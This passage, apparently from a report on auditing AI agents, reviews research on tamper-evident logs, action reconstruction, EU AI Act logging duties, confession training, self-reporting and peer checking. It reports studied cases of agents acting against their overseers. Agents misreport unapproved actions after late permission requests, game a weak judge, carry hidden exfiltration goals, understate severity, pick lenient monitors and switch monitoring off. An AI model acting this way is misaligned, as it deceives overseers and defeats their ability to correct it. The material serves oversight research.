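Hua and colleagues built a system that shows how much the form of the record matters. An agent's provider registers promises about the agent's behavior, such as emailing only people on a given list, and deposits money to back them. The promises can cover permission for destructive actions, the scope of actions, payments, recipients, or how often the agent may act. The terms go on a public blockchain, so the provider can't change them later.

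While the agent works, software in the harness records the name, arguments and result of each tool call, along with every permission decision. After each entry, the software signs a hash of the record so far and sends it to the user, and it periodically puts a hash on the blockchain. The full trace stays with the provider because it may contain private data. A user who suspects a breach files a claim and deposits a bond. The provider then has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, which compares it with the hashes and runs the test. If the test finds a violation, the user receives the promised payout and gets the bond back. The user is also paid if the trace is missing or doesn't match the hashes, so the provider gains nothing by losing the trace.

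In one test, the provider deleted an entry about a forbidden file write before putting any hash on the blockchain. The claim failed because the remaining trace looked compliant. When the user also held the signed hash sent right after the write, the trace did not match that hash and the claim succeeded. To stop a provider from running a call without ever logging it, the software announces each call to the user's program and waits until that program has stored the announcement.

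All this assumes that the provider installs the recording software faithfully, so the records would probably reach grade 2, not grade 3.

The evaluation used three benchmarks. In AgentDojo, attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. τ³-bench simulates customer service for an airline and a shop, and ClawsBench simulates office work. The table shows how many runs had at least one violation and in how many of those the system detected a violation.

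| Benchmark | Runs with violations | Detected from original records | Detected with added structured records |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 427 | 399 (93.4%) | Not tested |
| τ³-bench | 274 | 49 (17.9%) | 164 (59.9%) |
| ClawsBench | 8 | 3 (37.5%) | 3 (37.5%) |
| All | 709 | 451 (63.6%) | 566 (79.8%), with AgentDojo unchanged |

The entire improvement comes from τ³-bench. In AgentDojo, the tool call contains the recipient or web address, and the test only has to compare it with a list. Many rules in τ³-bench require the customer's consent before the agent changes a booking, and the customer gives it in the chat. A customer may write "yes, go ahead" after the agent has proposed two flights, and the agent may then book one of them at another price. A fixed test can't interpret the conversation to determine whether the customer agreed to that booking. Hua and colleagues added a tool that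 the agent uses to request approval for one exact call, and the harness stores the answer. Tests that read this record detected violations in 136 runs.

For the purchasing agent, the manager should likewise approve each purchase by pressing a button tied to a specific supplier, item and amount. If the agent then places an order for 14,000 euros when the manager approved 12,000, the mismatch is visible without anyone reading an email.

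Approvals in plain text also cause false alarms. One user asked an agent to email hotel details to a spouse and gave the spouse's email address in the request. The system flagged the email because the address wasn't on the structured list of recipients. Information given only in plain text caused 15 of the 22 false alarms, and disagreement over how to read a policy caused the other seven.

Structured records can't settle every case. In 81 of the runs that the system still missed, somebody would have to judge from the meaning of the text whether something the agent told the customer came from the customer or the tools. Logs of general-purpose tools may also not show what a command changed. If an agent runs a command that deletes files, the log can prove that a user approved the exact command, but not which files disappeared, so the company also needs a record from the file system.

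The detection rates depend on imperfect labels. Three language models labelled the τ³-bench and ClawsBench runs by majority vote, and people checked 30 runs from each benchmark. They agreed with the models on 27 of the τ³-bench runs and 24 of the ClawsBench runs, but the models had caught only one of the five violations that people found in the ClawsBench sample. With the structured records, the system raised false alarms in 7.4% of compliant runs, so if one run in a hundred contained a violation, about nine in ten alerts would be false.

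### Reconstructing an unrecorded action

If an action is missing from the log, the records before and after it sometimes leave only one explanation. Criado and Such built a monitor that lists every action an unobserved agent could have taken, removes those that contradict the known situation before or after, and examines what remains.

In the paper's example of robots in partly watched corridors, no camera recorded one robot leaving office E, but a camera later recorded it leaving office A. It must have entered A in between, while another robot was there. The paper calls this an identified violation because the monitor can determine which act broke the rule against entering an occupied office. A second robot left office D and could have reached only A or E, both occupied. The paper calls this a discovered violation because the monitor can determine that the robot broke the rule, but not which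 office it entered.

The company can apply the same method to a missing purchase. On Monday evening it has no open order for pumps. On Thursday morning pumps arrive with an invoice for 14,000 euros, and the ordering system contains no order for them. The supplier accepts orders only from the purchasing agent and one clerk, which leaves three possible explanations:

1. The agent used the ordering system. The system logs every order and this one is missing, so the company can rule this out.
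2. The clerk bought the pumps. The clerk was on leave all week with a locked account, so the company can rule this out too.
3. The agent accepted a quote by email on Tuesday or Wednesday. No record contradicts this.

The list of approvals is complete and shows none for pumps that week, so the agent broke rule (a) by committing the company without approval, whether it wrote on Tuesday or on Wednesday. The company can establish this without identifying the email. It could also find the breach from the weekly total if the agent had split the purchase into two emails for 7,000 euros each. But if a manager had approved the purchase on Wednesday at noon, the verdict would be "unknown", because the agent might have waited for the approval.

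The method works only if the list of explanations is complete. Criado and Such assume that the monitor knows the initial situation and that nothing changes except through the agents' actions. In a real company, a production manager may have phoned the supplier, or the supplier may have shipped pumps that nobody ordered. The company would be sensible to ask the supplier for the accepting email before accusing anyone, and the reconstruction shows which email to ask for.

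Reconstruction found considerably more violations in simulations with up to 500 offices and 250 robots. With cameras on 40% of corridors, an ordinary monitor detected 31% of violations, while a monitor using fast, approximate reconstruction identified 40% and discovered another 12%. With cameras on 80% of corridors, the ordinary monitor detected 78%, and the monitor using reconstruction identified or discovered 95%. With no cameras, neither monitor detected any violations.

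An exhaustive search of all combinations takes time that grows exponentially, so it was tested only in small scenarios. It did no better than the approximate method with the robots, but it did better in random scenarios with several rules and actions that depended on one another. When the monitor had a 40% chance of observing each action in these random scenarios, the exhaustive search detected 56% of violations, compared with 45% for the approximate method and 32% for an ordinary monitor.

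Reconstruction helps less with detecting omissions, such as a missing notice under rule (b), because the monitor can report that an agent missed a required action only when every agent's action at that step is known.

Even without logs, it is sometimes possible to tell which agent wrote a text. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in the text each agent generates, so that someone with the key can later identify the author of each passage. With four to six agents working together, it attributed 82% to 87% of the text units correctly. In a harder test without agent identifiers, agent-level attribution fell to between 21% and 25%, compared with 0% to 4% for other methods. The signal may help show which agent wrote an invented approval, but it can't show whether a real approval existed.

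### Choosing what to watch on a budget

Few companies can log everything, so they must choose which sources to pay for. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates the choice with a smart home that has three rules: nobody may raise the temperature setting, nobody may lower it, and nobody may open the window while the air conditioning is on. A window sensor costs 1 unit and a monitored control for the air conditioning costs 5, so a budget of 5 can't cover both. The window sensor detects no violations on its own, because it doesn't show whether the air conditioning is on. The control alone is enough to check both temperature rules perfectly.

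The method scores each set of sources by how many parts of each rule it makes visible: the regulated act and the conditions that start and end the rule. In this example, the control scores 8/3 out of a possible 3 and the window sensor 1/3. Software then adds sources one at a time, in one run by score and in another by score per unit of cost. In simulations, this detected more violations and cases of compliance than other fast methods and slightly fewer than an optimal selection, which takes too long to compute for realistic problems.

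Adding one source at a time works well because a new source never raises this score by more than it would have with fewer sources in place. Actual detection can differ, because some breaches, such as an unapproved order, show up only when the company combines two sources. The window sensor also scores a third of a point even though it detects nothing alone. Before buying the top-ranked sources, a company should check which ones must be combined to detect a breach of each rule.

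### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify when a system may present a risk or has been substantially modified. They must also help the provider monitor the system after the sale, and help the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, monitor its operation.

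Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as *The National Law Review* (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I.

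An agent that orders pumps is probably not high-risk, but one that ranks job applicants for the same company generally would be. Even for high-risk systems, the Act leaves most of the choices in this section open. Article 12 prescribes specific log fields only for certain biometric identification systems, and it doesn't specify who must be prevented from altering a log, so a provider-controlled grade 1 log might satisfy it. Six months can also be too short, because an auditor who reviews a year of purchases in January needs entries from the previous January.

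### What complete records cost

Recording hardly slows an agent down. Nian and colleagues report a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds from a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In Hua and colleagues' system, recording with signed hashes for the user takes less than 80 milliseconds per call, while an agent in their office tests needed 3.8 seconds per call. Blockchain fees came to less than one US cent per session. Neither paper's figures include the cost of storing full inputs for years.

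Privacy is a more serious obstacle. If the purchasing agent opens a personnel file and the log stores the result of every tool call, everyone who investigates the breach of rule (c) can read the file. The company could instead record the file's identifier, the account, the time and a hash of the content. An auditor with access to the archive can later confirm which version the agent received, and other readers of the log see only the hash. Hashing works badly for short, predictable content such as a salary, because someone can hash every plausible figure and look for a match.

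Nian and colleagues recommend selective recording, redaction, encryption and hashed summaries, and argue that privacy is a reason to design records better rather than abandon them. They concede that they haven't shown which of these methods preserve enough detail for an audit. With selective recording, a company that keeps only the fields needed for its current rules may be unable to answer a new question, such as whether the agent treated two suppliers equally last spring.

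A workable compromise is to keep the fields needed to check compliance with current rules for several years, and to encrypt the full inputs and delete them after a few months unless an investigation is open. The declaration of scope then has to list each deleted input, or an auditor may conclude that a deleted email was never sent.

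## Getting agents to report their own breaches

If the purchasing agent orders the pumps for 14,000 euros without approval, it could report this before anyone else notices, while the supplier still accepts cancellations. To do so, it must know that rule (a) applied, recognise that the order broke it, and be inclined to say so. If any of these is missing, the manager gets no report and can't tell why. The remedy depends on the cause. An agent that no longer has the rule needs to be given it again, while one that tends to hide its breaches needs training in honesty.

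### Knowing that the rule applied

An agent that works for hours produces more text than its model can process at once, so the software around it replaces older parts of the history with a summary, which is called compaction. If the approval limit was in an older part and the summary omits it, an agent that reviews its orders in the evening cannot check the pumps against the limit.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks in which a user eventually asked for something that a rule forbade, such as a purchase above a 100-dollar limit. No model broke a rule when it could see the full history, but after the history was compacted into a summary, the models broke rules in 30% of runs. Chen checked the summaries for five of the models and found no violations where the summary had kept the rule, but violations in 38% of runs where it had not. The problem mostly affected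 rules specific to one organisation. Models often refuse to delete a production database even without a rule against it, but they have no general reason to treat a purchase above 10,000 euros as needing a manager's approval.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points when a user had given a rule as a standing instruction, but caused no additional violations when the same rule was in the system message, which the software preserves. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), which studied four frontier models on long research and programming tasks, reports that about one in three rules was missing after the first compaction and about two in three after the tenth.

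Chen's remedy is to reinsert the rule after every compaction, which brought violations back to zero in the main test. A company can likewise include the rule when it asks for a self-report. If it asks "Did you commit the company to more than 10,000 euros without a manager's approval?", the agent doesn't have to remember the rule. But the agent still needs to know the facts. If another copy of the agent placed the first of two orders for 7,000 euros, the copy that placed the second may not know that the total exceeded the limit.

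Forgetting the rule can explain only some of agents' failures to report their breaches. Lee and colleagues had a model examine a sample of violations of rules in internal documents, and in 87 of 98 cases the agent had written the rule in its reasoning before it acted.

### Recognising the breach

An agent that has the rule and the facts may still judge its own actions too leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the risk or correctness of actions. Sometimes a user presented the action in a new conversation, and sometimes the model had just taken it in the same conversation. The models tended to rate an action as safer and more correct when it appeared as their own earlier output.

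In the test on program code, a working patch received a higher rating than a faulty one in about 99% of pairs when the model rated them in a new conversation. That fell to 92% when the question came as a follow-up and to 89% when the model rated the patch in the same answer. In extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Giving models more room to reason did not consistently help.

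Simply telling a model that it had written something made little difference in those experiments. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), however, all ten models rated text higher when it was labeled as their own than when it was labeled as another model's. Those models were rating quality, so Khullar and colleagues' results are closer to the purchasing agent's situation. A company can guard against both effects by showing the trace in a new conversation without naming the agent that produced it.

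A log can show that an agent placed two orders for 7,000 euros on one afternoon, but not whether it split them to stay under the limit. Asking the agent for its motive assumes that it can observe its own internal processing, an ability researchers call introspection. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a demanding standard for introspection. A model's description of its internal state must be accurate, must depend causally on that state, and must not be something the model could infer from its earlier output. A model that correctly calls itself a transformer may not meet this standard, because it may just be repeating what it learned in training.

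Lindsey tested this by inserting a pattern that represents a concept into a model's internal activity and asking whether the model noticed an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so about 20% of the time, with almost no false positives. Even these successes may show only that the model noticed something unusual. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) points to evidence that models cannot reliably distinguish a change to their internal states from a manipulation of their input. If the purchasing agent explains that it split the order because the supplier has two warehouses, the company has learned little about the agent's motive. The company can establish most breaches of rules (a) to (c) without knowing the motive, so it makes sense to ask the agent what it did, not why.

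### Being disposed to say so

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) studied cases where agents had both the rule and the facts. In its simulated tasks, one fact decided whether an action was authorised. When agents had read that fact but still acted without authorisation, their final reports were false in 5% of cases for Gemma 4, 7% for gpt-oss, 46% for Qwen 3.8 and 71% for Muse Glimmer.

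False reports often followed a late request for permission, in which the agent had already acted but asked as if it had not. When permission was denied, the agent reported that it could not proceed. For example, the purchasing agent could order the pumps at 9:00, ask the manager at 10:00, receive a refusal and report that it had bought nothing. Across 1,081 violations, 70% of reports were false after a late request, compared with 8% otherwise. Some of that gap comes from Muse Glimmer, which often asked late and misreported about 70% of its violations either way. With model and task held constant, a false report was still 2.8 times as likely after a late request. Showing agents the true log of their actions reduced these false reports only from 80% to 71%, so poor memory was probably not the main cause.

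The agents' final reports in Lee and colleagues' study show a similar overall pattern. Of 178 sampled violations, the agent disclosed 67 as violations, with or without an excuse, and falsely claimed compliance in 60. In another 49, it described the action without calling it a violation, and in two it left the violation out of the report. The six models that broke rules most often also disclosed their violations least often.

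The two studies rank individual models differently. Gemma 4 26B was among the worst at reporting honestly in Lee and colleagues' sample and among the best in Fayyazi and colleagues', while Qwen 3.8 27B did better in the first than in the second. The first sample has only 10 to 20 reports for each of these models, and the studies define a false report differently. Still, honest reporting in someone else's test isn't a good reason for a company to choose a model for its purchasing agent.

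Even a good result in the company's own test may not hold for the next version of the model. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a model 20 times on arithmetic puzzles with the same procedure, rewarding only correct answers. The 20 versions solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. In another experiment, that share ranged from 19% to 85% when only the way the computer grouped its calculations changed. The model was small, with 1.5 billion parameters, and admitting a wrong sum is easier than admitting an unapproved purchase. But Feng and colleagues propose a general explanation, which is that behaviour the reward doesn't specify can drift during training. Use of a polite phrase also varied widely between versions, but when they tied the phrase to an explicit cue, 19 of 20 versions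 used it perfectly at the end of training.

### Confession training

OpenAI's researchers reward models for reporting honestly. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that completes its task and then writes a second output, the confession. The confession lists the objectives the answer should have met, says whether it met each one, and notes any uncertainties or judgement calls. Another model judges the confession and rewards it only for honesty. Admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the reward the model received for the task. Barak and colleagues compare this to a tip line where callers can turn themselves in, collect the reward and keep what they gained from the offence.

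A model that learns to fool the judge of its task could also learn to fool the judge of its confession. Barak and colleagues expect honesty to be easier than fooling the second judge. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem properly and a 50% chance of tricking the tests, so training for the task reward favours the trick. If denying the trick also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, admitting it earns more on average as long as the judge accepts an honest admission more than 50% of the time.

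They expect the judge to accept most honest admissions because these are easy to write and easy to check. The model can point to the trick, so the judge has to check only that place instead of searching the whole answer for faults. If the purchasing agent confesses, "I ordered pumps for 14,000 euros at 9:00 and had no approval," a judge needs to look up two records. However, the argument depends on the judge being more likely to accept an honest admission than a false denial. A judge that believed almost every denial would reward lying, however easy the truth was to verify.

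In one experiment, Barak and colleagues used a weak judge to grade both the model's answers and its confessions. The model had to write texts whose sentences had prescribed lengths, such as 12 and 18 words. The judge counted badly, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that were not 12 words long. During training, the judge became worse at noticing that the texts broke the rule, yet the accuracy of the confessions rose to nearly 100%. This is the most encouraging result for practical use, because a company's judge will also be fallible. However, the experiment involved only one kind of trick, and one that is easy to describe.

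A later training run improved confessions mainly when the model had misbehaved. The model more often stated that it had failed an objective, where previously it had only said it was unsure. That may reflect more careful checking as much as greater honesty. Both are useful to a company, but more careful checking doesn't mean that the agent would admit something it was trying to hide. Results appeared to get worse on one test, which looked for deliberately poor performance. Most of the apparent failures were borderline, because the models admitted that they had submitted wrong answers but didn't say they had done so to avoid a threshold that would have stopped their deployment.

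Barak and colleagues describe several limits of confessions. Models are more likely to give a wrong confession when they are confused than when they misbehave intentionally. If the purchasing agent believes that the 48 hours in rule (b) start when it opens an email, it will honestly report that a late notice was on time. A confession may also omit problems that nobody asked about. An agent questioned about approvals may not mention that it showed one supplier another supplier's quote, though a monitor that reads its reasoning might notice this. Confessions also come after the fact, so they can help someone cancel the pumps but don't prevent the agent from ordering them.

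### Training on admitted mistakes

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) found that a model can learn to admit serious misconduct from simple examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short dialogues about school-level facts. The model answered correctly in half of the dialogues and falsely in the other half. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and in these training examples the model always told the truth.

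They then gave the model a normal task along with a second objective, and told it to keep that objective secret. In one task, it had to book flights for visitors but secretly use only American Airlines, even though other airlines were much cheaper. In another, it planned a day trip while secretly sending the user's location to an outside address. Afterwards, an interrogator asked whether it had hidden goals. The fine-tuned model reached an F1 score of 0.98, and the original model scored 0. F1 combines precision with the share of real cases found, so 0.98 means the model admitted nearly every hidden objective and rarely invented one. The interrogator also recovered 28% to 100% of the details from the fine-tuned model, depending on the task, and none from the original.

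Half of the test runs had a hidden objective. In the other half, the model falsely admitted to having one 0% to 1% of the time. The share of admissions that are true would be lower where hidden objectives are rarer.

Most of the effect disappeared when Li and colleagues taught the model only to admit false answers already in the dialogue, without training it to produce them. It also mostly disappeared when the admissions matched the facts but contradicted what the model believed. The model seems to have learned to disclose what it believes to be true, which again leaves honest mistakes undetected.

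After fine-tuning, the model's compliance with system instructions that conflicted with a user's request fell from 72% to 61%. This is the most awkward side effect for a company, because the purchasing agent's own rules may be system instructions, so the training could cause some of the breaches it is supposed to reveal. The training also didn't make the model less likely to carry out its hidden objectives.

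One way to avoid the side effect is to leave the agent unchanged and have a fine-tuned copy answer questions about the agent's trace. Li and colleagues found that this worked somewhat less well than fine-tuning the agent itself for detecting a hidden objective, and considerably less well for recovering the objective's content, but still much better than questioning the original model. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains the honest persona in a small add-on to the model and switches the add-on off while the agent works, so the training can't change how the agent behaves.

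Li and colleagues also caution that telling a model to keep a secret may give it only a weak incentive to hide it. All the hidden objectives were written in the prompt, and a model that acquired an objective during training might be unable to put it into words. The admissions were also about instructions the model had received, whether or not it had followed them. A breach of rule (a), by contrast, is something the purchasing agent does, and nobody would have told it to.

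### When agents may choose whether to report

Most companies use models without such training. *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* examined whether four of them (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.6) would report their own misbehaviour when given a tool for doing so. Each model could use the tool to contact an AI or human monitor, giving the type of misbehaviour, its severity and a quotation as evidence.

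The study covered three kinds of misbehaviour, with 50 cases of each. Sycophancy meant letting a hint sway the answer to a maths or science problem. Reward hacking meant using a hint that looked like a leaked answer. Bias meant tailoring advice to a personal attribute such as the user's age. GPT-5 read each session and decided whether it warranted a report.

When reporting was optional, the models filed reports in about 16% of warranted cases on average. Reports rose to 87% of the number of warranted cases when the instructions required at least one call to the monitoring tools, and to 147% when the instructions tied the model's evaluation to making a call. These aren't detection rates, since a figure above 100% means the models filed more reports than there were cases to report. Under the mandatory instruction, gpt-oss-120b filed reports in about 72% of cases, although only 57% warranted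 one, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rate rose from zero to just 22%.

The study concludes that models never reported high-severity misbehaviour. More precisely, no model ever described its own misbehaviour as highly severe. Across all conditions, the models reported 478 cases that GPT-5 rated as medium or high, but they rated 474 of them low. A manager who read only the reports marked "high" would therefore have seen none of these cases.

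The models also tended to choose lenient recipients. Given an AI monitor and one human, most chose the AI and gave efficiency as the reason, although the tool descriptions didn't mention it. When junior, senior and lead human monitors were available, the models mostly chose the AI or the junior and almost never the lead. Some models also turned monitoring off, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in 47% of runs in one condition.

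These results are weaker evidence about contract and policy breaches than the low percentage suggests. The set of cases is small, and another model decided which of them counted as misbehaviour. That model was told to assume that the hint had influenced the answer if the two matched and the session showed no reasoning. The study attributes silence to unwillingness because the models are good at using tools, but a model that can call a tool may still not recognise that it did something wrong, especially if it only took a 68-year-old's age into account in financial advice. An unapproved order for 14,000 euros is much less ambiguous, so the purchasing agent might report it more often, or might have more reason to hide it.

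None of the four models had been trained to use these reporting tools either. According to the same study's review of earlier work, agents trained to report their own misbehaviour can leave less of it undetected than comparable outside monitors do. The 16% is therefore best read as evidence that an untrained agent may have breached an obligation even if it was given a reporting tool and didn't use it.

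### When reporting pays

Economists studied incentives for self-reporting long before anyone trained a language model to confess. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, considered people who have broken a rule and must decide whether to tell the authority. If *r* is the penalty after a report, *S* the full penalty without one, and *p* the chance of being caught, reporting pays when

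*r* < *p* × *S*.

Suppose a clerk who makes an unapproved purchase loses 1,000 euros of bonus if an audit finds it, and audits find one in four such purchases. Staying silent then costs the clerk 250 euros on average. If the company takes 240 euros from a clerk who reports, reporting is cheaper than staying silent, and an unapproved purchase still costs almost as much as before. Taking nothing would give the clerk a stronger reason to report, but a clerk who planned to report could then make unapproved purchases without losing any money.

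In confession training, reward corresponds to the bonus. The model loses none of its task reward by confessing, so *r* is zero, and honesty earns more expected reward than denial as long as the judge is more likely to reward it. As with the clerk, confession without a penalty does nothing to discourage the misbehaviour itself. If a developer started deducting task reward for whatever a model confessed, *r* would rise and the model could learn to deny. The same could happen if a company used its agent's self-reports as examples of bad behaviour in the next round of training.

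The inequality is a poor guide to how a deployed agent will behave. Unlike a clerk, who knows the odds and cares about the bonus, the purchasing agent has no bonus, and its disposition comes mainly from earlier training. Mentioning penalties in its instructions may change its behaviour, but it may not weigh them as the inequality assumes. The inequality also covers only those who have broken a rule. If reporting itself earns a reward, an agent with nothing to report also has a reason to report, which can lead to extra reports like those in the monitorability study.

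The calculation applies much better to the people who run the agent. A provider that loses a customer after every reported breach has a reason to switch off self-reporting, and the customer can change that by agreeing to a smaller penalty for breaches the provider discloses promptly.

### Practical choices

A company should ask an agent about breaches while somebody can still act on the answer. For the pumps, that means soon after the order, within the supplier's cancellation period. For rule (b), a timer should trigger the question before the 48 hours run out and again when they end. The software should also ask before each compaction, because the summary may omit both the rule and the details of the breach.

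It helps to ask an agent twice whether it broke a rule. In the original conversation, the agent has the most information about what it was doing, but it tends to be lenient with itself. The same model is more likely to recognise the breach in a new conversation, when shown the rule and the relevant part of the trace. If the two answers differ, a person should review what the agent did.

How a question is asked affects the answer. Li and colleagues got the most admissions when they began with fixed-choice questions and only then asked for details. Starting with open questions led to more denials. Questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden goals or compliance. A form for the purchasing agent could look like this:

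| Field | Filled in by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the rule in force | Software | The agent may no longer have it |
| Did this purchase break the rule: yes, no or unsure? | Agent | A fixed choice is harder to avoid than an open question |
| What happened, and which log entry shows it? | Agent | A person can check one entry quickly |
| Times of the commitment and of the request for approval | Software, from the log | Reveals a request made after the purchase |
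| Anything else the manager should know | Agent | Leaves room for breaches that nobody thought to ask about |

The form leaves out severity because agents understate it. Before relying on the form's wording, the company should also test it on its own agent with staged breaches. Fayyazi and colleagues tested a prompt called an evidence contract, which more than doubled the share of candid reports from Muse Glimmer in one set of runs. But with gpt-oss, the same prompt raised the share of false claims of compliance from 16% to 42%. The company should repeat its test whenever the provider updates the model.

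The agent shouldn't choose who receives the report. The software can send every report to the same person, who has the authority to cancel an order and is not the manager waiting for the pumps. It should also store a copy that the agent cannot withdraw. An AI model can sort the reports, but letting it dismiss them would recreate the lenient recipient that agents prefer.

Whoever receives a report should check it against the log before acting, because agents also confess to things they haven't done. In *Did you lie?* (2026), Llama-3.3-70B falsely admitted to four traits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions. Two Qwen models did so on 0% to 2.5%. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes a control model that gave a specific, plausible confession although it had no hidden trait. Cancelling a properly approved order because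 of a false confession could stop production.

If the report is true, the company should correct the cause without penalizing the agent or provider for reporting it. It can cancel the pumps, repair the approval step and, if necessary, lower the agent's spending limit. It should make the same changes when an auditor finds the breach, so that an agent or provider gains nothing by staying silent. It should also keep checking a sample of the purchases for which the agent reported no breach. Without these checks, the company can't estimate how many breaches go unreported or tell whether an agent that has stopped reporting has also stopped breaking rules.

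## Using reports from other agents

Suppose the purchasing agent accepts the 14,000-euro pumps by email. The company's monitoring service finds nothing because it reads only the ordering system, but the supplier's sales agent has the email. Other agents often hold such evidence because they receive an agent's messages, take over its unfinished work, and wait for things it promised. Under rule (b), the sales agent can report whether it received a notice of delay, while the purchasing agent's log has no entry for a notice the agent never sent.

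This knowledge helps the company only if peers look for breaches and report them truthfully. A peer may have no reason to check another agent's work. It may also gain by falsely accusing a competitor or by keeping quiet about a partner's breach.

### Paying agents to check one another

Checking takes time and computing power, and usually brings the checker nothing. In *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Alechina, Halpern, Kash and Logan propose to pay checkers in tokens, which agents also need to use the system. Their scheme doesn't rely on fines, because in an open system an agent can leave instead of paying and return under another name.

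Their example is a website where agents post content and a norm forbids, for instance, copyrighted images. A post is worth 1 to the agent that submits it, and checking a post costs the checker a smaller amount, *α*. In the simpler version, agents break the norm only by accident, in a share *b* of their posts. Each round works as follows:

1. The system picks an agent at random to submit a post. The agent pays one token to another randomly chosen agent whose balance is below a cap.
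2. The agent asks for volunteers to check the post. Every agent with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. If the post complies, it appears on the website and the checker earns nothing.
4. If the post breaks the norm, the system discards it. A randomly chosen agent with enough tokens then pays the checker 1/*b* tokens.

If one post in five breaks the norm, the reward for finding a violation is five tokens, so a checker earns one token per check on average, which is the price of a post. The agents pay one another directly so that the number of tokens stays constant. If a central bank paid the rewards, a lucky run of checks could leave every agent with plenty of tokens and no reason to volunteer as a checker, and an unlucky run could leave many agents unable to afford a post.

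The paper proves that this works in equilibrium if there are enough agents and they care enough about future benefits. For some threshold *k*, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by behaving differently from the others. Each post is then checked by at least one agent, and enforcement is perfect. But there is also an equilibrium in which no agent checks any posts, so the operator should announce the threshold it wants agents to use.

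Enforcement cannot be perfect when agents break the norm on purpose because a forbidden post is worth more to them, say *κ* instead of 1. If checkers caught every violation, no agent would attempt one. Checkers would then never earn a reward, so they would claim to have checked without doing so, and agents would again gain from violations.

The operator can still make violations rare. It chooses a tolerable violation rate, *β\**, and after each submission asks for a check with probability 1 − 1/*κ*. If a forbidden post is worth twice as much as a permitted one (*κ* = 2), agents check half of all posts. A violation then brings 2 × ½ = 1 on average, the same as a compliant post. With a tolerable rate of 1%, the reward for finding a violation is 100 tokens. If the observed rate, *β*, clearly differs from *β\**, the operator changes the probability of a check to 1 − *β\**/(*βκ*). In this example,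 a rise in the observed rate to 2% would increase checks from 50% to 75% of posts.

Checkers earn income only from violations, so the system needs some to occur. A company could perhaps plant fake breaches for its agents to find, so that checking stays worthwhile when real breaches are rare.

The paper's simulations tested whether the tokens stay well distributed. With 1,000 agents, two tokens per agent on average, a threshold of five and one bad post in five, the distribution stayed very close to the predicted one for a million rounds. When the simulation started from the most unequal distribution possible, it came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent. With only 100 agents, the largest deviation was ten times as large, which the paper still describes as tolerable. The simulations did not test whether real agents would do the checking, because the simulated agents followed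 the threshold rule by design.

Two agents could try to exploit the scheme by having one break the norm so the other can collect the reward. Random selection makes this unprofitable, since a partner is as likely to have to pay the reward as to receive it. New agents start without tokens, so an agent that has spent its tokens gains nothing by rejoining under a new name.

The scheme covers only prohibitions, so it would not find a missing notice under rule (b). It also assumes that a check always finds a violation and that anyone can confirm the evidence almost instantly. Comparing an order with a list of approvals comes close to meeting these assumptions, but judging whether a price was reasonable does not. When violations are accidental, checking increases total welfare only if the damage from each one exceeds (*b* + *α*)/*b*. If 2% of posts are bad (*b* = 0.02) and a check costs a tenth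 of a post's value (*α* = 0.1), the damage has to exceed six times that value.

### Agents rarely check what other agents tell them

Most language-model agents aren't paid in tokens, and they seem to do little checking on their own initiative. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents acted for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent had its own documents, tools and credentials, and could communicate with the others only through messages. The 488 scenarios included legal work, security incidents and contract negotiations.

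No agent in any run fetched a document or queried a source again to check a peer's factual claim. Agents sometimes redid a peer's calculation, but they accepted its claims about files, records and access without checking them. One lead agent received quotations from several websites from a peer and reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" without opening any of the sites.

Agents also failed to act on contradictions they had noticed. A merchant told a shopping agent that an item would be back in stock in 18 days, but a warehouse list showed units available. The agent noted the contradiction and gave up the purchase anyway. In contract negotiations, agents often recorded that no evidence supported an offer but didn't conclude that the other side had deceived them.

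Software tagged most of these traces and people verified the important tags, so Shekkizhar and colleagues may have missed some checks. They also don't claim to measure how often each model fails. But a few missed checks wouldn't change their main finding that a company can't count on its agents to verify one another's statements unless they are told to.

The agents did perform checks that the procedure forced on them. In one scenario, an automatic comparison rejected a result because two sets of numbers differed by up to 13.76. The company can likewise prevent its invoice agent from releasing a payment above 10,000 euros until software has matched the order with an approval. It should tell the agent where the approvals are, because agents in the study mostly contacted a peer when the task said that the peer held a missing document, and often contacted nobody otherwise.

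### False reports against competitors

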